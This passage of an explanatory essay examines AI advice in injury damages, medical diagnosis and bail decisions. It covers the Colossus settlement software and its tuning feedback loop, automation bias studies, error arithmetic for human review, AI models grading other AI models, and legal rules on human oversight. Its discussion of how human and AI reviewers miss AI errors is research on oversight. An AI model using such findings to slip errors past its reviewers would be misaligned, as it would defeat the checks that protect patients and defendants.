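4. The adjuster entered medical bills, lost wages and any share of the blame by hand, and the program added or subtracted them.

The curve came from recent settlements. Allstate updated it every 12 to 18 months, a process called tuning, and divided the country into 119 regions to reflect local differences. Two people with the same severity points could therefore get different suggestions if they lived in different regions.

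According to Jacobs's *From Colossus to ChatGPT*, critics objected that the program took a "one-size-fits-all" approach that could disregard how an injury had affected a particular person's life. According to Computer Sciences Corporation's 2009 annual report, the plaintiffs in *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, an Arkansas class action, alleged that the company, other software makers and dozens of insurers had conspired to use such programs to reduce payments, and had concealed how the programs worked and what was wrong with them.

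The plaintiffs filed the case on 7 February 2005. (Jacobs gives 2005 as the year the court approved the settlement, but the annual report shows that the company agreed to it only in February 2009, with a final hearing due that August.) Southeast Texas Record's *CSC settles out of Colossus class action* reports that the company would publish an explanation of severity points and tuning, and would tell insurers that the program's figure was "only a tool" and should not be the sole basis for a payment. The settlement also provided $28 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees and costs. The company denied wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court decided whether its software had led to underpayment.

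Regulators from four states examined the same question at Allstate, using data on nearly two million claims. They found no institutional underpayment, but they wanted closer supervision of how staff chose the settlements used for tuning. They did not open individual claim files, so they made no finding about whether any particular person had received too little. It is also unclear what they could have compared the payments with, because the lack of a right answer that makes awards hard to set also makes underpayment hard to prove.

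Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and not to reward staff for settling above or below the program's figure. It also paid $10 million into a fund to help regulators learn to examine such software. *Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared* (PropertyCasualty360, 2010) quotes a New York official as saying that the program had been a "black box to regulators".

### How low payments could carry forward

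Tuning can create a feedback loop, because the program's suggestions influence settlements, which then influence its suggestions. Suppose Colossus suggests $20,000 for a neck injury and adjusters settle for 5% less on average. After the next tuning it suggests $19,000, and adjusters again settle for 5% less. After ten rounds, the suggestion is 20,000 × 0.95¹⁰, or about $12,000. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each step is small. By 2010, Allstate had tuned the program at least ten times in every region.

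There is no proof that this happened. Allstate used Colossus for only about half of its car injury claims, and people could refuse an offer and go to court, which would have raised the figures again. Westfield, another insurer in the *Hensley* case, said it paid 40% more than the program's benchmarks, and payments like that would raise later suggestions.

A language model trained on past awards could create the same loop in court, particularly if juries saw its figures and their awards were then used to train it. A court could weaken the loop by regularly having some juries decide without seeing the model's figure, and updating the model only on those juries' awards.

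### What is known about language models

There is very little evidence on language models and damages. In March 2026, a human mock jury and 100 simulated jurors considered the same invented case in Nashville. A woman had hurt her ankle on a bar's mechanical bull and then broken her leg when a drunk customer hit the vehicle she was riding in. Both groups leaned towards the bar, and *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) calls the result a tie. But the human jury would have awarded a little over $50,000 if it had been required to choose a sum, and the simulated jury's figure was $200,000.

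An AI estimate that differs fourfold from a human jury's figure is a poor basis for a settlement offer. The difference doesn't show that the AI was wrong, though, because another human jury might also have said $200,000. Reeves and Yeykelis report testing 10,000 combinations of simulated jurors, but reshuffling the same 100 jurors does not add new opinions. Yeykelis runs Viewpoints.ai, the company whose researchers created the simulation, and has an interest in calling it a success.

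Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, provides better evidence on a related question. He compared more than 10,000 simulated judgements about what is reasonable in negligence, contracts and consent with people's judgements. Each model answered in separate sessions that differed in one fact, such as whether a safety precaution was common or rare. In the negligence study, some models' judgements, like people's, depended more on what others usually do than on whether the precaution was worth its cost.

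The models generally took account of the same factors as people but often gave them different weights. That may not change the answer to a yes-or-no question, but almost any difference in weights will change an award of damages, because the award is a sum of money. A model could take account of a scar, a limp and lost sleep and still recommend four times what a jury would give. Arbel did not test awards, so his results don't show how often this happens.

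No published study seems to have measured how much awards vary across language models, or across different wordings of the same request. Researchers could use Arbel's method to give several models the case of the lost leg hundreds of times, with no request, a request for $1 million and a request for $5 million, and compare the spread of awards with that of human jurors. The results would also show whether the amount a lawyer requests anchors the models' awards, which seems likely given how far skilled advocacy sways AI judges.

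### Similar awards and unusual injuries

There is a strong case for giving jurors some guidance on damages. If two people lose a leg in the same way, with the same effect on their lives, one should not get three times as much because different jurors heard the case. Bavli and Mozer's experiment is good evidence that information about other awards can reduce the role of luck, and an AI system could find comparable cases far faster than a lawyer can.

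Guidance is most likely to fail people like Lillian Walters. The closest past cases to hers might be other thyroid operations that went wrong, but most of those patients, unlike her, could presumably still eat dinner with their families. An average of their awards would have been far too low for her. Hans and colleagues similarly object that fixed schedules of awards can push jurors towards similar sums for meaningfully different injuries. A language model could at least take a description of her meals into account, which Colossus could do only if its profiles had a place for it. But the model would have few past awards from which to learn how much to award for that loss.

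A single figure seems the worst way to present such information. A range of past awards, with a short description of each injury, would let jurors see that Walters was worse off than everyone on the list and award more. A court could also ask jurors to agree on how serious the injury was before showing them any numbers, since they judge severity reasonably well without help. Researchers would still have to test whether that order weakens the anchoring effect.

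## Whether human review makes AI advice safe

The usual compromise between the three views is that AI advises and a person decides. A court could show jurors an AI system's range of damages for the lost leg and leave the award to them. A radiologist can review a scan that software has flagged and still report that nothing is wrong. This arrangement keeps both the machine's accuracy and a person who can be held accountable for the outcome.

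Human review protects patients and defendants only if the reviewer can recognise bad advice, has time to look for it, and feels free to reject it. Researchers have tested all three conditions, and the results are less reassuring than the idea of human review suggests.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them are seriously wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of those 200 errors stop 160 and let 40 through. In general:

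errors that get through = recommendations × error rate × share of errors missed

A better system makes fewer errors, but people who rarely find one may stop looking carefully. The figures below are invented.

| Seriously wrong | Errors in 10,000 | Reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 60 |
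| 0.2% | 20 | None | 20 |

If an AI system's error rate halves but reviewers miss twice as large a share of the errors, just as many errors reach patients. If reviewers' attention falls further, patients end up worse off. But if errors become rare enough, the system is safer even when reviewers catch none of them than the original system was with good review.

When errors are rare, review also takes more time for each error caught. At two minutes per recommendation, checking all 10,000 takes about 333 hours. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, that is about two hours of work per error caught when there are 200 errors, and almost 21 hours when there are 20. In the second case, a hospital manager might reasonably ask whether the doctors' time would be better spent on other work.

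Reviewers can also make good advice worse, like the observer who overruled Meehl's formula whenever a professor looked tired. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of the sound recommendations. If the AI's error rate is 2%, they prevent 160 errors and add 98. If it is 0.2%, they prevent at most 20 and add about 100, so review does more harm than good unless the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes.

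### Doctors working with AI

On average, language models make doctors slightly better at diagnosis. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of 498 doctors and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Their 2026 update of 42 studies found a gain of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). A gain of that size would move an average doctor to about the 59th percentile of doctors working without AI. Most of the trials were preprints or used simulated cases, so the effect in a real clinic could be larger or smaller.

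A trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model product that European regulators have cleared for medical use, found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three difficult cases from published reports. Half could use the software, and the rest used their usual resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives their scores before and after they looked anything up.

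| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed cut the time doctors needed by more than half, which matters in a crowded hospital. But it also raised their average confidence from 39% to 57%, although those who used it were right only 33.3% of the time. The software alone was right equally often. The doctors may have been copying its answers, and the researchers reported signs of substantial over-reliance, but with only three cases the match could easily be a coincidence.

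Doctors have sometimes done worse with a model than the model did alone. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A better way of combining the two can narrow this gap. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*), the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the doctors' score in either order.

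The same pattern appears in other fields. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks on them were small. Still, a 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found similar results.

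A person and an AI together can outperform either alone only if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work between them. This suggests that instead of checking every answer, a doctor could take the history and find out what the patient wants while the AI works on the list of possible diagnoses. But the finding is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ from the rest in other ways.

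### When the advice is wrong

Average accuracy can hide the cases where review matters most. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when checking it themselves would have shown it was wrong. Researchers measure this bias by deliberately giving people false advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

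| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If reviewers in the earlier example caught errors at these rates, about 160 of the 200 errors would get past the inexperienced group and 109 past the most experienced, both far above 40. The experiment may overstate the problem, since nobody's health depended on the answers and a rating on a scale leaves more room for doubt than a missing leg. But it shows that professional experience helps people resist bad advice, though they still accept some of it.

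Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

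Doctors who received the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right about 62% of the time on the three with errors. That would mean they resisted the bad advice more often than not, but the errors still lowered their accuracy on those cases by almost 30 points. The doctors also had 75 minutes for the six cases, more time per case than many doctors get in practice.

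Outside experiments, automation bias is hard to tell from learning. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. AI software put the scans it flagged at the top of the radiologist's queue, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The radiologists rejected 30% of these flags in the first year and 12% by the second.

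Whether the fall in rejections was an improvement depends on how many of the flags were false. If 10 in every 100 were false alarms, radiologists who rejected 30 must have dismissed at least 20 real clots, so a fall to 12 would be a large improvement. But if 25 in every 100 were false, radiologists who rejected only 12 must have accepted at least 13 false alarms, and some patients would have taken blood thinners for clots they didn't have. The researchers say that either explanation could account for the change. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, but they are too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

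Even after years of using the AI, some radiologists also rejected half of its flags, while others rejected almost none. A patient's protection against a false alarm therefore depended on who was on shift, which is one of the inconsistencies that AI was supposed to reduce.

### Judges who see a risk score

Human review of AI advice has been tested better in courts than in most hospitals, because researchers have been able to choose at random which bail cases a judge decides with a risk score in view. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person without payment or to impose conditions such as cash bail.

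Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it, and in about 75.5% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation had some influence on the judge's decisions but did not make them more accurate.

Accuracy is hard to measure here because when a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues addressed this by using the random assignment, which makes the cases with and without a score alike on average. They counted cash bail as correct only for people who would have missed court or broken the law if released without it. By that standard, following the PSA alone gave worse results than the judge's decisions,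 largely because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have done neither. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A rule against overriding the algorithm would have improved most judges' decisions but prevented the 10% from making better ones.

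These studies concern different courts and algorithms, so they don't contradict each other. A court can't tell from them whether its own judges improve on a score, and has to check, preferably judge by judge.

Judges also overrule scores very often, which counts against the fear that they will simply obey them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the PSA covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. When the tool recommended release without payment, judges followed the recommendation in about 20% of cases if they couldn't see it and about 28% if they could. In the rest, they were harsher than the tool recommended.

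The Utah judges never met the defendants. They decided from the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and whatever criminal record they chose to look up online, so they could learn nothing from a defendant's face or his lawyer's explanation. Decisions made this way satisfy a rule that a person must decide, but they offer little of what defenders of human judgement value.

### The cost of disagreeing

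A reviewer who sees that the advice is wrong may still hesitate to reject it, because a mistake looks worse if a machine had warned against it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in *NEJM AI* in 2025 with more than 1,300 members of the public who acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The versions differed only in what they mentioned about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist:

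| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version of the case. When the AI had found the bleed, almost 17 more jurors in every 100 blamed the radiologist than when no AI was involved. Agreeing with an AI that had also missed it did not clearly reduce the blame unless jurors were told how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed.

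Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case but much less of it in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" (quoted in Garris, 2025, *Fault Lines*). Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the effect in a courtroom could be quite different.

Still, radiologists have reason to take the result seriously. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually sends the patient for another test and isn't sued, while one who rejects a true alarm may face a jury like this. Accepting doubtful flags is therefore safest for the radiologist, even when the patient would be better off without the extra scan or biopsy. This may also be partly why the radiologists in the hospital study came to reject fewer flags, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

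A follow-up experiment suggests that the order of work matters to jurors. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes 282 mock jurors who each read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert, nearly 75% of jurors found fault. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 53% did. Reading twice takes longer, and it affected only how jurors judged the mistake, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's first.

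A recommendation can give judges an excuse as well as a warning. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions made with and without explicit recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this is because judges would face less blame for mistakes. If someone they released committed a crime, they could point out that the official tool had recommended leniency.

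That may be a good result where judges had been jailing people because they feared criticism in the newspapers. But it weakens the argument that having a human decide keeps someone accountable, because part of the judge's blame now shifts to a formula that no one can question in court.

### Asking a second AI to check

A second AI might do some of the reviewing, since it doesn't get tired as people do. If 40 errors get past the doctors and the second system independently catches 70% of them, 12 remain. If it tends to miss the same errors as the first system and catches 20%, 32 remain.

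Some evidence suggests that a second opinion from AI can help doctors resist bad AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings of the advice by three models from other companies or model families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't establish how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

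This design uses AI to direct a doctor's attention, not replace it. Good warnings let her spend ten minutes on one doubtful case instead of one minute on each of ten. But a mistaken green light may make her even less likely to find an error, and the trial's average score doesn't rule out that this happened in some cases.

Other projects use AI to grade AI answers without a doctor, mainly to save money. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and six clinicians rated about 3,000 answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Some answers came from language models and others from clinicians, and the raters scored each one on 11 criteria.

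The AI raters agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, and gave nearly the same scores when they rated an answer again. The most expensive model cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician, so rating 10,000 answers would cost roughly $1,200 instead of almost $92,000.

But the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 graded much more harshly than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. A weighted panel of several models matched the clinicians on five criteria. Some models also gave higher marks to longer answers, which could reward padding.

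The most worrying result concerned demographic bias, the risk that an answer treats some groups of patients unfairly. Local clinicians saw potential bias in some of the answers, but almost every AI rating on this criterion was perfect. A hospital that looked only at how well the AI raters agreed would have concluded that the answers were free of bias, when the raters had probably missed it. As with three AI jurors, agreement between models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

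The clinicians were an imperfect standard. They often disagreed with each other, and they favoured answers written by other people more strongly than the models favoured answers from their own model family. The researchers also gave the models simple instructions, without Rwandan guidelines or examples that might have helped.

An AI rater did much better on a narrower task, sorting answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians. AI checking seems most reliable when people can write down exactly what counts as an error. Human reviewers are most useful for catching faults that nobody thought to define, because AI checking is least reliable there.

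### What the law asks of the person

Lawmakers mostly treat human review as a safeguard and try to ensure that it is real. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if judges use it to research the facts and the law or to apply the law to a case, or if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision in court.

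Most of these duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, limits when a machine alone can make decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Having a person merely sign off on a score may therefore not satisfy the law.

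Elsewhere, the rules put the duty on the judge:

- **England and Wales.** Official guidance, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It advises against using AI chatbots for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't verify.
- **United States.** Interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial work to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify whatever an AI system produces.
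- **India.** The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy forbids the state's district judges to use AI to reach findings or to decide on orders and judgments. Courts must also keep a record of each use and of how a person checked the result.

The Kerala policy is the strictest of these because it keeps AI advice out of the decision itself. This reduces the risk of automation bias but also rules out any improvement that good advice could bring. The English and American guidance allows more uses but depends on judges verifying what they read, and a judge can verify a citation much more easily than a recommendation of 30 months in prison.

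None of these texts sets a share of errors that a reviewer has to catch. Hospitals and courts could measure what share their reviewers catch by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation and correcting it before it reaches a patient or defendant. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with images of weapons added to bag scans. A hospital whose doctors caught 80% of the planted errors would have some reason to rely on their review, but if they caught only 20%, it would know that their signatures protected the hospital more than the patients.
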